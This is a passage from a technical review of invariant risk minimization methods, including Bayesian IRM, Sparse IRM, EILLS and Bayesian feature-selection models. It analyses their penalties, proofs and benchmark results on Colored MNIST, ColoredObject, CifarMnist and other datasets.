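Exact posteriors are seldom available for classification, so the method approximates them. It considers only Gaussians that give each coefficient its own mean and variance and ignore correlations between coefficients. From these it picks the one that maximizes

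$$\mathbb{E}_{q'}[\ln p(D_e \mid w, \Phi)] - \mathrm{KL}(q' \,\|\, p_0),$$

where $p_0$ is the prior, a Gaussian centred on zero, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The pooled posterior comes from the same calculation on all the data.

Each training step draws a batch from every environment, computes the features and updates the pooled posterior. It then derives each environment's posterior from the pooled one, draws classifiers from all these posteriors and updates the representation. To save time, the method keeps the pooled variance for each environment's posterior and moves the pooled mean one gradient step towards a better fit to that environment. The published formula has the opposite sign, which would make the fit worse. Like meta-IRM and BLOC-IRM, the method replaces the lower-level problem with a single step.

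### What the width of the posterior contributes

In the one-slope example with 1,000 examples per environment, the terms in braces add up to 39.5. Comparing the best single slopes gives 40, so using posteriors makes almost no difference. With 10 examples per environment, the single slopes give 0.40 and the posteriors give −0.07. The Bayesian penalty disappears because 10 examples are only weak evidence that the slopes differ.

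This correction is well calibrated. When the true slopes are equal and the prior is very wide, fitting two separate slopes still gives a log-likelihood 0.5 higher on average than fitting a shared one, because each slope fits some of the noise in its own data. Averaging over a posterior lowers the expected log-likelihood by 0.5 per coefficient, once for the pooled posterior and twice for the two separate ones, so it reduces the penalty by exactly 0.5. The average penalty on an invariant feature is therefore zero. Adversarial methods lack this correction, so sampling noise gave even $X_1$ a positive gap.

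The prior matters mainly when data are scarce. If its standard deviation were 0.1 instead of 1, the penalty with 10 examples would be −0.58. Both separate posteriors would stay close to zero, while the pooled one, with twice as much data, would move further towards the slopes that fit. A tight prior can therefore hide a real difference and even reward it. The network could also cancel the prior's effect by enlarging its features, unless something limits their size.

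Ignoring correlations does less harm than one might expect. When the classifier uses both features of the running example, the approximation makes each coefficient's standard deviation in environment 1 about 18% too small. But the expected log-likelihood falls by 0.5 per coefficient, which is the correct amount.

### Sharing the noise

The method estimates both expectations by drawing random classifiers. A draw from a Gaussian is $w = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and $\varepsilon$ is a standard normal number. Using a new $\varepsilon$ for each posterior can make the difference between the two log-likelihoods mostly noise.

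Suppose both posteriors are centred on the best slope with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$. A draw that lies $\varepsilon$ standard deviations from the best slope has a log-likelihood $\varepsilon^2/2$ below the maximum. If the two posteriors use independent draws $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$, the estimated penalty is $(\varepsilon^2 - \varepsilon'^2)/2$, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 however large $n$ is. If they use the same $\varepsilon$, the two terms cancel and the estimate is zero. Lin and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimate falls only in inverse proportion to the number of draws when the noise is independent, but vanishes as the data grow when the noise is shared.

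### Experiments

The 2022 experiments used four datasets. The synthetic regression resembles the running example, with two invariant and two spurious features. ColoredObject places photographed objects on coloured backgrounds, and CifarMnist joins a photograph to a handwritten digit. The shortcut is the background colour in ColoredObject and the digit in CifarMnist. In both, it matches the label in 99.9% of images in one training environment, 70% in the other and 10% at test time. The penalty weight was 10,000 throughout. The table gives test error for the regression and test accuracy for the other datasets, averaged over three runs.

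| Method | Regression, 500 examples | Colored MNIST, 5,000 images | ColoredObject | CifarMnist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 28.7 | 21.0% | 49.8% | 39.5% |
| IRMv1 | 13.8 | 26.2% | 71.4% | 51.3% |
| V-REx | 15.1 | 32.6% | 73.2% | 50.1% |
| Invariant Rationalization | 13.7 | 25.4% | 73.5% | 52.3% |
| Bayesian IRM | 3.9 | 60.0% | 78.1% | 59.3% |
| ERM without the shortcut | 1.0 | 64.2% | 85.3% | 83.7% |

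Bayesian IRM was best on all four, although on CifarMnist it still scored 24 points below a network trained without the shortcut. Its advantage depended on data being scarce. Its regression error was 1.8 with 5,000 examples, compared with 2.2 for IRMv1. On Colored MNIST with 50,000 images, it scored 70.0% and V-REx scored 69.1%.

Larger networks reduced the Bayesian method's accuracy only slightly. With 10,000 Colored MNIST images, widening the hidden layers from 64 to 1,024 units lowered its accuracy from 67.4% to 63.5%, and V-REx's from 55.2% to 32.4%. The Bayesian method's reliance on colour also fell towards zero along with its penalty, whereas the other methods still relied on colour after their penalties had fallen close to zero.

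Lin and colleagues also tested DILU, an earlier method that learns a distribution over classifiers and makes their outputs match for examples with the same label. It beat IRMv1 on small Colored MNIST training sets but scored only 56.2% on ColoredObject, so a distribution over classifiers isn't enough by itself. They suggest that label noise causes DILU to match examples from different classes.

In the ablations on 20,000 Colored MNIST images, the complete method scored 67.0%. Estimating each environment's posterior without the one-step shortcut gave 67.3%. Using independent noise lowered the score to 63.9%. Replacing the distributions with single classifiers lowered it to 57.3%, the same score as Invariant Rationalization, which also compares single classifiers, on the same data. The distributions therefore account for nearly all of the improvement over Invariant Rationalization.

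Training took 1.5 times as long as IRMv1 with the small Colored MNIST network and 1.1 times as long with a ResNet-18. Prediction takes no extra time because it needs no random draws.

### When the representation has memorized the data

Bayesian IRM puts a distribution on the classifier but treats the representation as known, so averaging over classifiers corrects for overfitting by the classifier but not by the representation. Suppose the representation has memorized the training set and outputs each example's label as its only feature. The best slope is then 1 in every environment, so the posteriors match, and no other representation fits the data better. The objective as written would therefore select this representation.

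Research on other Bayesian last layers points to the same weakness. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, notes that such methods ignore uncertainty about the features. In a toy regression in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2021), a Gaussian process (a Bayesian model of functions) on top of learned features overfitted more than an ordinary network with the same feature extractor. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) found similar failures on image data and fixed them by treating the whole network as uncertain. The models that failed learn their features by maximizing the marginal likelihood. Bayesian IRM does not, so the comparison is only suggestive.

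Yet Bayesian IRM did not memorize in practice. With 10,000 Colored MNIST images, it had 66.7% accuracy in training and 66.4% at test time, compared with 86.4% and 35.6% for IRMv1. A simplification in Lin and colleagues' appendix suggests why. It fixes the mean of a scalar classifier at 1, as IRMv1 does, and leaves the variance $\sigma^2$ for the experimenter to tune. Nothing then remains of the prior or of the estimated posterior. What remains is the risk averaged over a randomly rescaled prediction:

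$$\tilde R_e(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[R_e\big((\mu + \sigma\varepsilon)\,\Phi\big)\big].$$

After one small gradient step, the penalty is proportional to the squared derivative of $\tilde R_e$ at $\mu = 1$, which is IRMv1's penalty with noise in the classifier.

The noise can increase the penalty for memorization. If a network gives every correct training label log-odds of 10, IRMv1's squared gradient is about 0.0000002. The squared gradient of the averaged risk is about 0.00008 with $\sigma = 0.25$ and about 2.6 with $\sigma = 1$. A wide distribution includes negative multipliers, which turn confident correct predictions into confident mistakes.

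The noise can have this effect even if it is unrelated to invariance. Suppose a network's log-odds all have the same size. The averaged gradient can then be zero only if the network's training accuracy is below the probability that the multiplier is positive, which is 84% for $\sigma = 1$. This excludes full memorization, as well as the colour predictor that satisfies the exact constraint by memorizing a few of its mistakes, because that predictor is right 90% of the time. But it would also exclude an invariant predictor with 90% accuracy, so a good value of $\sigma$ depends on how noisy the labels are.

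However, limiting training accuracy cannot be the whole explanation. With ten times the usual weight decay, IRMv1 had a similar training accuracy of 65.3% but a test accuracy of only 49.8%. The noise evidently kept the penalty informative while the network was learning. This explanation also doesn't account for the improvement in regression if the simplified version produced those results, because with squared error, equal variances cancel and the penalty becomes the ordinary optimality gap.

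### Equal posteriors and a shared optimum

Lin and colleagues motivate their penalty by arguing that an invariant representation has the same feature distribution, and so the same posterior, in every environment. But IRM allows the feature distribution to differ. Lopez-Paz points out that with cross-entropy and unrestricted classifiers, the constraint only requires the label to be independent of the environment given the features. If $X_1$ had variance 1 in one environment and 4 in the other, its best coefficient would still be 1 in both, but the posteriors would differ. With 1,000 examples from each environment, their standard deviations would be about 0.03 and 0.016.

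The penalty compares expected log-likelihoods and does not require identical posteriors, although the method's motivation suggests that it does. In this example, with known noise and a wide prior, the penalty still averages zero on $X_1$ because the changes in the two environments' terms cancel.

The proof that the penalty vanishes on invariant features does use the stronger assumption. It also treats the pooled posterior as if it came from one environment's share of the data, which makes all the posteriors equally wide. Without this step, the total penalty on $X_1$ has a standard deviation of about 0.7 regardless of the number of examples, and it vanishes only when divided by that number. The proof also relies on a classical theorem about posteriors for fixed features. *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* (2026), a study of networks for molecules, points out that the posterior of an output layer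 depends on features learned from the data, which the classical setting does not allow for.

### Bayesian models that select features

More recent Bayesian models use a posterior over which features to select. They fit regressions to given features, so they have no network that could memorize the data, but they cannot learn a representation from raw images.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, treat the invariant subset $S$ as the unknown. For each subset they fit one conditional distribution of the label to the pooled data, $g$, and one to each environment, $p_e$. The posterior is

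$$p(S \mid D)\ \propto\ p(S) \prod_e \prod_i \frac{g(y_{ei} \mid x_{ei}^S)}{p_e(y_{ei} \mid x_{ei}^S)}.$$

The logarithm of the product is minus the optimality gap in log-likelihood, so this posterior penalizes the same quantity as the adversarial methods but has no weight to tune. In the running example with Gaussian variables, the gap from using both features is about 0.061 per example. With 100 examples per environment, the pair is therefore about 190,000 times less probable than $X_1$ alone, ignoring sampling noise and the prior.

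But the formula does not give more weight to subsets that predict the label better. In the running example, the label has the same distribution in both environments, so the empty subset is as invariant as $X_1$, and the posterior is split between them. Minimizing IRM's objective would select $X_1$. Wu and colleagues assume that only one subset is invariant and acknowledge that the posterior otherwise spreads over several. Under that assumption, they prove that the posterior converges on the right subset, and converges faster when the environments differ more.

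The exact calculation must consider up to $2^p$ subsets of $p$ features. A faster approximation, BIP-VI, gives each feature its own independent probability of belonging to the subset. In simulations with 450 features and up to 40 environments, its most probable subset was almost always exactly right once there were enough environments. The competing methods, which first had to narrow the features to ten candidates, almost never found the right subset. BIP-VI's probabilities were less useful as a measure of confidence. Even with 40 environments, it gave the correct subset a probability below 0.2, because it multiplies the probabilities for all 450 features and a little uncertainty about each greatly lowers the product.

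Wu and colleagues also looked for yeast genes whose deletion changes the activity of a target gene, using 6,169 candidates for each target and only two environments. BIP-VI had the highest precision of the methods tested. Held-out deletion experiments confirmed 371 of its predictions, compared with 67 for invariant causal prediction, though BIP-VI found only 27 of the 67 that invariant causal prediction got right. The main limitation of BIP-VI is that it treats the fitted distributions as exact, whereas Bayesian IRM was designed to account for uncertainty in the fit.

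Madaleno, Sand and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction*, avoid the search over subsets by fitting a single regression on all features. Each feature has a separate coefficient in each environment, and these coefficients come from a shared distribution with an unknown mean and spread. The method accepts a feature if its effect is clearly non-zero and a *pooling factor* gives little sign that its coefficient varies between environments. They prove that this factor tends to 1 if the coefficients are equal and to 0 otherwise.

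A cause can fail this test because of the other features in the regression. In the running example, the coefficients on $(X_1, X_2)$ are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.2), so the method would reject both features, although $X_1$ alone is invariant. Madaleno and colleagues nevertheless report that their method never included a wrong feature in Wu and colleagues' simulations with ten features. As environments were added, it recovered the exact subset almost as often as Wu and colleagues' method did.

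Zhang, Shen and Zhang (2026), in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression*, assign each feature one of two roles. A feature either helps determine the label, with one coefficient shared by all environments, or responds to the label, with a separate coefficient in each environment. In simulations with ten features, this model recovered the exact invariant set more often than the next best, Wu and colleagues' model. Differences between environments helped more than additional data: three environments of 25 examples each, one with reversed spurious effects, gave better results than two identical environments of 50 each. Zhang, Shen and Zhang also prove that, as the data grow, ordinary Bayesian feature selection on pooled data increasingly favors the full set of features over the invariant set, unless the spurious effects cancel across environments.

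## Sparsity constraints on the representation

Zhou and colleagues showed that a linear model with more features than examples can satisfy the IRM constraint using noise alone. To counter this kind of memorization, their method, Sparse IRM, keeps only a fixed number of weights active throughout training, so that the network has no spare weights for fitting noise. The method did very well in their experiments, but the networks they trained were probably still large enough to memorize the data.

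### A budget of active weights

Let $\Phi$ be the weights of the representation, $v$ the classifier, and $m$ a mask that multiplies each weight in $\Phi$ by 0 or 1. Sparse IRM solves

$$\min_{v,\,\Phi,\,m}\ \sum_e R_e(v, m \circ \Phi) + \lambda J(v, m \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad m_i \in \{0,1\},\ \ \sum_i m_i \le K.$$

The penalty $J$ is either IRMv1's squared gradient or the variance of the risks, as in V-REx. The budget $K$ is the maximum number of active weights.

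Gradient descent cannot train a mask whose entries jump between 0 and 1. Zhou and colleagues therefore make each $m_i$ a random variable that equals 1 with probability $s_i$, and they minimize the expected objective subject to $\sum_i s_i \le K$. The budget then limits the expected number of active weights. At each step the method draws a soft version of the mask,

$$\tilde m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ln\frac{s_i}{1-s_i} + g_{1i} - g_{0i}}{\tau}\right),$$

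where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $g_{1i}$ and $g_{0i}$ are random draws from a Gumbel distribution. When the temperature $\tau$ is small, nearly every $\tilde m_i$ is close to 0 or 1, and the chance that it is above one half is exactly $s_i$. Since $\tilde m_i$ changes smoothly with $s_i$, the probabilities have gradients.

The method then takes a gradient step on the weights and another on the probabilities. If the probabilities now add up to more than $K$, a projection lowers them all by the same amount, stopping at 0. With $K = 1.5$, for example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 become 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Once the total reaches $K$, one weight's probability can rise only if others fall. After training, the method draws one mask and keeps that network.

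The mask removes weights rather than features. Du and Banerjee point out that the representation can still output a full set of features, all of which the classifier uses.

### Pruning after training

MRM, a 2021 method by Dinghuai Zhang and colleagues, trains the full network first and then searches for a good subnetwork inside it. Zhou and colleagues object that this may be too late, because in their linear model, full training can produce a predictor that uses only spurious and random features. The invariant features then have weights near zero, so pruning small weights discards these features permanently.

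Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning*, studied the same weakness in a trained linear classifier. One feature, the invariant one, always equals the label, and many spurious features each match the label with probability $p > 1/2$. Pruning keeps each weight with a learned probability. Their upper bound on the training error falls with every spurious weight that pruning keeps, while their bound on the test error, for data without the spurious correlation, depends only on keeping the invariant weight. The two bounds coincide if the training data contain enough counterexamples that each spurious feature matches the label only half the time. Because these are bounds rather than exact errors, they suggest but do not prove that pruning will keep the spurious weights.

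Park and colleagues' analysis has no invariance penalty, and its logic does not depend on when pruning happens. Sparsity without such a penalty should therefore do little, as Zhou and colleagues found on Colored MNIST. With 50,000 images and 640 units per layer, ERM scored 22.6% on reversed colours and sparse ERM scored 23.5%.

### The theorem for linear models

Zhou and colleagues' theorem covers a linear model that selects features directly. Its data resemble the running example, with $d_{\text{inv}}$ invariant features among $d$ in total, and the rest either spurious or random. There are two environments with $n$ examples each. If $K = d_{\text{inv}}$ and

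$$n > Q_1 + Q_2 \ln(d/\delta),$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the invariant features have a strictly lower objective than any other set of at most $K$ features. The theorem assumes that every invariant feature explains at least some minimum share of the label's variance and that the noise in every spurious feature differs between the environments. It also sets the penalty weight $\lambda$ in proportion to the label noise. The proof uses the optimality gap as the penalty, which IRMv1's squared gradient only approximates.

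Any other set of at most $d_{\text{inv}}$ features must leave out an invariant feature. Replacing it with a random feature makes the model explain less of the label, and replacing it with a spurious feature raises the penalty. Chance correlations can't make up for this when the model may use only a few features. In the earlier case of 200 random features and 100 examples, all 200 together fit the labels perfectly, but the best two explain only about 15% of the labels' variance. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of $d$ because the number of alternative sets is roughly $d^K$.

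This argument requires $K = d_{\text{inv}}$. If $K$ is one larger, the model can keep every invariant feature and add a random one that happens to fit the noise in both environments, and if $K$ is one smaller, the model must drop an invariant feature. The constants $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are very loose. They grow with $K$, with the square of $\lambda$ and with the inverse square of the weakest invariant feature's contribution. In the running example they equal millions of examples per environment, although a few hundred are enough to tell $X_1$ from $X_2$.

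### Results by width, data and task

In 2022, Zhou and colleagues tested the method on Colored MNIST, on a version of it with ten digits and ten colours, and on the ColoredObject and CifarMnist images. The table gives test accuracy in per cent with IRMv1's penalty. The last column shows ERM trained without the shortcut.

| Task and training images | Network | IRMv1 | MRM | Sparse IRM | No shortcut |
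|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 50,000 | 160 units | 68.5 | 68.3 | 70.0 | 72.9 |
| Colored MNIST, 50,000 | 640 units | 60.2 | 69.3 | 73.6 | 74.5 |
| Colored MNIST, 20,000 | 160 units | 62.4 | 65.0 | 65.9 | 67.3 |
| Colored MNIST, 20,000 | 640 units | 36.8 | 53.6 | 68.5 | 71.6 |
| Ten digits, 50,000 | 640 units | 57.5 | 55.9 | 69.5 | 75.7 |
| Ten digits, 20,000 | 640 units | 41.2 | 43.4 | 63.3 | 71.3 |
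| ColoredObject | ResNet-18 | 72.5 | 58.4 | 87.4 | 87.9 |
| CifarMnist | ResNet-18 | 51.3 | 56.7 | 63.9 | 83.7 |

Unlike IRMv1, Sparse IRM improved as the networks got wider. On ColoredObject, Sparse IRM almost matched a network trained without the shortcut, but on CifarMnist it was 20 points behind.

The abstract claims a gain of up to 29% over state-of-the-art methods. This is the difference between Sparse IRM's 87.4% and MRM's 58.4% on ColoredObject. But MRM did badly there, scoring 14 points below unpruned IRMv1. The gain over the strongest competing method, Bayesian IRM at 78.1%, was 9.3 points. The corresponding gain was 4.6 points on CifarMnist, and only 2.2 on ColoredObject when Sparse IRM used the V-REx penalty. The paper also mentions a gap of up to 40%, but the largest in its tables is about 32 points, over IRMv1 on the small Colored MNIST training set.

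Zhou and colleagues also checked whether each method's representation still contained the colour by training a new network to predict an image's colour from it. The predictions were right for 89.2% of test images with IRMv1, 83.4% with MRM and 50.0% with Sparse IRM, which is chance. This is stronger evidence than test accuracy that a method has removed the colour, because a classifier can ignore a colour that its representation still contains.

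It is less clear that the budget is the cause. The published algorithm keeps half of the weights. In the 640-unit network, that leaves about 330,000 active weights for 20,000 or 50,000 images, which is probably enough to memorize them. Yet Sparse IRM did not memorize them. On the ten-digit task, where 20% of the labels are wrong, it reached 79.2% training accuracy, while IRMv1 reached 89.8%. Randomness may explain part of the difference. While the probabilities lie between 0 and 1, every step trains a different random subnetwork, much as dropout does, which makes individual examples harder to memorize. Noise may have helped Bayesian IRM in a similar way.

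### The 2025 reanalysis

Du and Banerjee give what they call the "first correct non-asymptotic analysis" of sparse IRM, meaning one that is valid for a finite number of examples. They found that Zhou and colleagues' proof mixes up sample quantities with quantities from the true distribution when it bounds how far each environment's fitted classifier is from its true optimum.

They object in particular to an identity that expresses a difference in training risk as a squared distance between coefficients, but this identity is exact for least squares. Their other objection, that the proof omits a term for misspecified models, is serious. The proof uses an error bound for a regression whose only noise is the label noise, but the proof has to cover every subset of features, including wrong ones. In environment 2 of the running example, a regression on $X_2$ alone has residual variance 1.33, although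 the label noise has variance 1. If the variables are not Gaussian, the residual may also depend on the feature.

Their corrected theorem reaches a similar conclusion. If the model may use at most $d_{\text{inv}}$ features, the invariant set has the lowest objective once the number of examples per environment exceeds a polynomial in $d_{\text{inv}}$ times the logarithm of $d$. But the theorem assumes a modified data model, in which each spurious or random feature has its own scale. In the original model, every spurious feature carries the label at full strength, and the bounds again depend on the total number of features. The bounds avoid this dependence only if the combined strength of the spurious features stays fixed as their number grows, so that each becomes weaker.

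The theorem also assumes that all the subsets can be compared, but there are about 40 quadrillion ways to choose 10 features out of 212. Du and Banerjee therefore propose *iterative hard thresholding*, which takes an ordinary gradient step on the last layer, keeps the $s$ largest weights and sets the rest to zero. They prove that for linear regression the result is close to the ideal coefficients. The error bound has one term that shrinks as data are added and another that they treat as a constant, so it does not guarantee that the method selects exactly the right features.

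As written, the penalty in this guarantee includes the gradient for features that the classifier does not use, so it penalizes the correct coefficients (1, 0) in the running example. With a budget of one feature and a very large penalty weight, the best solution selects $X_1$, but with a coefficient close to 1.5 instead of 1.

In the 2025 experiments, the cheaper method did better than the mask on one of two tasks:

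| Method | CifarMnist, ResNet-18 | Extra training time over ERM | Ten-digit Colored MNIST, 390 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 44.9% | – | 28.3% |
| IRMv1 | 52.9% | 0% | 58.9% |
| IRMv1 with a mask, as in Sparse IRM | 57.3% | 23% | 65.2% |
| IRMv1 with hard thresholding | 62.4% | 4% | 63.0% |
| ERM without the shortcut | 77.9% | – | 71.4% |

These results also cast doubt on the idea that sparsity works by preventing memorization. On the ten-digit task, the mask had the best test accuracy of the methods exposed to the shortcut, but also the highest training accuracy, 92.2% compared with 90.0% for ERM. On CifarMnist, the sparse methods removed only 12% of the weights, but hard thresholding cut the sum of the absolute weights in the last layer from 18.7 to 9.1. Deleting the smallest 12% of the weights would reduce the sum by much less, so the thresholding must have changed how the remaining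 weights trained.

### Invariant least squares

Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, search over subsets of features without fixing their number in advance. Their estimator, EILLS, penalizes the gradient only for features with a non-zero coefficient:

$$\min_\beta\ \sum_e \mathbb{E}_e\big[(Y - \beta^\top X)^2\big] + \gamma \sum_{j:\,\beta_j \neq 0}\ \sum_e \Big(\mathbb{E}_e\big[(Y - \beta^\top X)X_j\big]\Big)^2.$$

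The penalty is zero exactly when, in every environment, $\beta$ is the best linear predictor on the features it uses. For linear regression with feature selection, this is the IRM constraint. As in FAIR, unused features do not contribute to the penalty, so it is zero for the coefficients (1, 0).

Like FAIR, EILLS assumes that a true set of features has a stable relation to the label and that comparing environments can detect every harmful alternative. For EILLS, the second assumption means that any set containing a feature correlated with the label noise in the pooled data has different least-squares coefficients in at least two environments. If $\gamma$ is also large enough, the true coefficients uniquely minimize the objective, and the estimator's error shrinks at the usual rate for linear regression. The estimator may still keep some harmless unrelated features, which an extra penalty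 on the number of features can remove.

The theorem's threshold for $\gamma$ is conservative. In the running example it is about 179, but any $\gamma$ above about 1.9 is enough when the distributions are known. Like the adversarial methods, EILLS needs a larger weight when the environments are similar, and too large a weight is harmful in finite samples. In one simulation with 300 examples per environment, values of $\gamma$ from 15 to 3,000 removed all the spurious features and kept the three causes. Above 4,000, sampling noise in the penalty outweighed the prediction error, and the estimator began to drop causes.

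That simulation had 12 candidate features and two environments. The squared error of pooled least squares stayed near 4 regardless of the amount of data, while EILLS had an error of about 0.1 with 200 examples per environment. As in the tests of FAIR, IRM improved only slightly on pooled least squares.

The condition for success can fail in unexpected ways. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, the label has variance 1, half of it from $X_1$, and $X_2 = sY$ plus noise of variance 1. If $s$ is 2 in one environment and 0.5 in the other, the best coefficient on $X_2$ alone is 0.4 in both. Its total risk also equals that of $X_1$, so the exact IRM problem does not distinguish between them. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* resolves this case by also requiring the risk to be the same in every environment. The risk is 0.5 in both environments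 for $X_1$, but 0.2 and 0.8 for $X_2$. However, this requirement would rule out the right features if the label were noisier in one environment than in another.

The guarantee requires a lot of computation. Knight, Jobe and Duan (2025), in *Fast and robust invariant generalized linear models*, note that EILLS solves a separate quadratic problem for every subset of the features, or about a billion problems for 30 features. They replace each coefficient with a product $a_j b_j$, where $a_j$ lies between 0 and 1 and represents the decision to include the feature. They multiply the penalty on the corresponding gradient by $a_j^2$ and add a penalty on $a_j(1-a_j)$ to push $a_j$ towards 0 or 1.

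This brings back the shrinking-feature problem of IRMv0. A coefficient of 0.5 can be the product of $a_j = 0.01$ and $b_j = 50$. This choice divides the gradient penalty by 10,000 and also makes the other penalty tiny, so the true optimum is again the ERM solution. Knight and colleagues alternate between updating $a$ and $b$, and report good results in simulations and in predicting kidney disease from health records.

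Mixed-integer programming keeps the decision to include or exclude each feature exact. The 2026 paper on convex mixed-integer programming uses branch and bound, a search that discards whole groups of subsets after proving that none contains the best one. If the search is stopped early, it still gives a bound on how far the current solution is from the optimum. In simulations, the method recovered the causes much more accurately than competing methods as the number of features grew.

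### When a small budget does not help

Sparse IRM assumes that a few features carry the stable signal. Suppose instead that $X_1$ in the running example is the sum of ten independent causes, each with variance 0.1, and that the model receives each cause as a separate feature. With a budget of one feature, a single cause gives a risk of 1.9, while $X_2$ gives an average risk of 1.11. The model therefore selects $X_2$ unless the weight on the optimality gap exceeds 7.1. Above that weight it selects one of the causes, but the resulting predictor is barely better than always predicting 0. When $X_1$ was a single feature, the model selected it under the same budget without any penalty.

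A larger budget solves this only if there is enough data to detect weak features. The version of EILLS that penalizes the number of features needs a number of examples that grows with the number of true features divided by the square of the smallest coefficient. If a fixed amount of signal is spread evenly over $k$ features, the number of examples needed grows with $k^2$, whereas ordinary subset selection without spurious features needs a number proportional to $k$.

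Limiting the number of weights creates another problem, because a stable feature may take more weights to compute than a shortcut. Arjovsky and colleagues warned in 2019 that low-capacity models tend to use spurious correlations that are simple to detect. On Colored MNIST, a few weights are enough to compare the red and green channels, but recognizing a digit takes many. As the limit tightens, the network would lose the ability to recognize digits before it lost the ability to distinguish colours.

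A budget also doesn't help against a spurious feature that is stronger than all the invariant ones. Suppose the noise in $X_2$ has variance 0.1 in environment 1 and 0.4 in environment 2. $X_2$ alone has a total risk of 0.44, compared with 2 for $X_1$, and its optimality gaps add up to only 0.016. The penalty weight must exceed 98 for the model to reject $X_2$, whether the budget is one feature or two. *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (2021) uses a similar one-feature budget to argue that sparsity and the invariance constraint are both necessary. A model without the constraint may choose the spurious feature, and one without the budget also uses features that only happen to look invariant in training.

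Finally, the user must choose the sparsity budget, $K$ or $s$. Zhou and colleagues say their method is not sensitive to $K$. Du and Banerjee chose $s$ by a grid search on each dataset and found that small changes hardly affected accuracy. Neither finding shows how to choose the budget when the shortcut is unknown. On held-out images that resemble the Colored MNIST training data, a network that follows colour scores 85% and one that follows shape scores at most 75%, so validation accuracy would favour any budget that lets the network keep the colour. Holding out a whole environment would be a better test, but these datasets have only two, and the invariance penalty needs at least two for training.

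## The methods compared on the same tests

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduced a method and compared it with a few older ones, and each paper used its own networks, tuning and amount of data. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed BLOC-IRM, ran the broadest comparison in 2023, testing eight IRM methods and ERM on seven image datasets with ten runs each. They first corrected two practices that later work had copied from the original Colored MNIST experiments: computing every gradient on the whole training set, and testing in a single environment.

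### Smaller batches

Zhang and colleagues argue that gradients computed on all 50,000 images contain too little randomness for training to escape poor local minima. When they switched to batches of about 1,000 images, the average accuracy of the seven existing methods on Colored MNIST rose from 67.0% to 68.4%. Three techniques designed for large batches helped less, with the best reaching 67.6%.

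The weakest methods gained the most. IRMv0, which trains a free classifier with a gradient penalty, rose from 65.4% to 68.4%, and the ensemble game rose from 65.7% to 67.7%. Bayesian IRM gained less, rising from 67.9% to 68.7%. The difference between the best and worst methods shrank from 2.5 points to 1.1, so more than half of the original difference came from the training procedure.

Batch size may not be the only cause. Zhang and colleagues retuned the penalty weight, learning rate and warm-up period for small batches but kept the original settings for full batches. The small-batch runs also made ten to twenty times as many updates.

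Small batches can change the penalty too. If an implementation squares the gradient of a batch of $B$ examples, the expected result is

$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{B}\Big)\big|\nabla_w R_e\big|^2 + \frac{1}{B}\,\mathbb{E}_e\big[|\nabla_w \ell|^2\big].$$

Label noise keeps the second term above zero even for an invariant predictor. For the best shape-based predictor on Colored MNIST with a batch size of 1,024, the term is only about 0.0002, but the penalty weight of one million used in these experiments raises it to about 220. Training would then favour less confident predictions, which is a different goal from invariance.

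### Nineteen test environments

The usual Colored MNIST test flips the colour in 90% of images. Zhang and colleagues instead used 19 test environments, with flip rates from 5% to 95%. They reported the average accuracy and the gap in accuracy between the best and worst environments.

With full-batch training, the game had the highest accuracy of three methods at the usual rate of 90%, and IRMv1 had the lowest. Below 40%, the order was reversed. IRMv1 also had a higher average than the game (67.1% against 65.5%). The third method, Fishr, which matches the variance of the gradients across environments, came second in both rankings.

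The reversal occurred because the game had learned to predict *against* the colour, as it had on Structured Noise Fashion MNIST. This mistake raises accuracy on the usual test but not the average over all 19 environments. A predictor's accuracy changes linearly with the flip rate, so that average is its accuracy when colour carries no information, and the gap shows how much it depends on colour. The game's gap was 8.8 points. Since it did best at a high flip rate, its accuracy probably rose from about 62% at a rate of 10% to about 70% at 90%.

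### Results across datasets

The table gives average accuracy in per cent after both corrections. The CelebA task is to recognize smiles, with hair colour as the shortcut. VLCS contains photographs from four collections, and PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

| Method | Colored MNIST | ColoredObject | CelebA | VLCS | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 49.2 | 41.1 | 72.4 | 63.2 | 70.0 |
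| IRMv1 | 68.3 | 64.4 | 72.5 | 62.7 | 68.9 |
| Ensemble game | 67.7 | 62.9 | 72.2 | 62.3 | 68.1 |
| Bayesian IRM | 68.7 | 65.1 | 72.9 | 63.3 | 69.3 |
| Sparse IRM | 68.8 | 65.0 | 72.4 | 62.9 | 69.5 |
| BLOC-IRM | 69.5 | 66.0 | 73.4 | 63.6 | 70.3 |
| ERM without colour | 73.4 | – | – | – | – |

On the two datasets with artificial colours, every IRM method beat ERM by at least 18 points, while the IRM methods differed from one another by about 3 points at most. On Colored MNIST, the IRM methods had gaps of only 1 to 2 points, compared with 90.7 for ERM, which is close to the maximum possible, so they had largely stopped using colour. They still scored 4 to 6 points below a network trained on grey images, so their main remaining weakness was in recognizing shape.

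On the other three datasets, BLOC-IRM beat ERM only narrowly, by 1 point on CelebA and 0.4 points on VLCS and PACS. The game and IRMv1 fell below ERM on VLCS and PACS. ERM's accuracy also varied slightly less across the PACS environments, with a gap of 14.3 points compared with 14.7 for BLOC-IRM.

The VLCS and PACS averages are a weak measure of performance in new environments, because three of the four test environments also supplied the training data. A method that lost 4 points in the unseen environment and none in the other three would lose only 1 point on average.

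### Whether the differences exceed the noise

BLOC-IRM's lead over ERM on PACS is 0.36 points before rounding. The standard deviations over ten runs are 0.21 and 0.35, so the lead is nearly three standard errors and, by that measure, unlikely to be due to random initialization.

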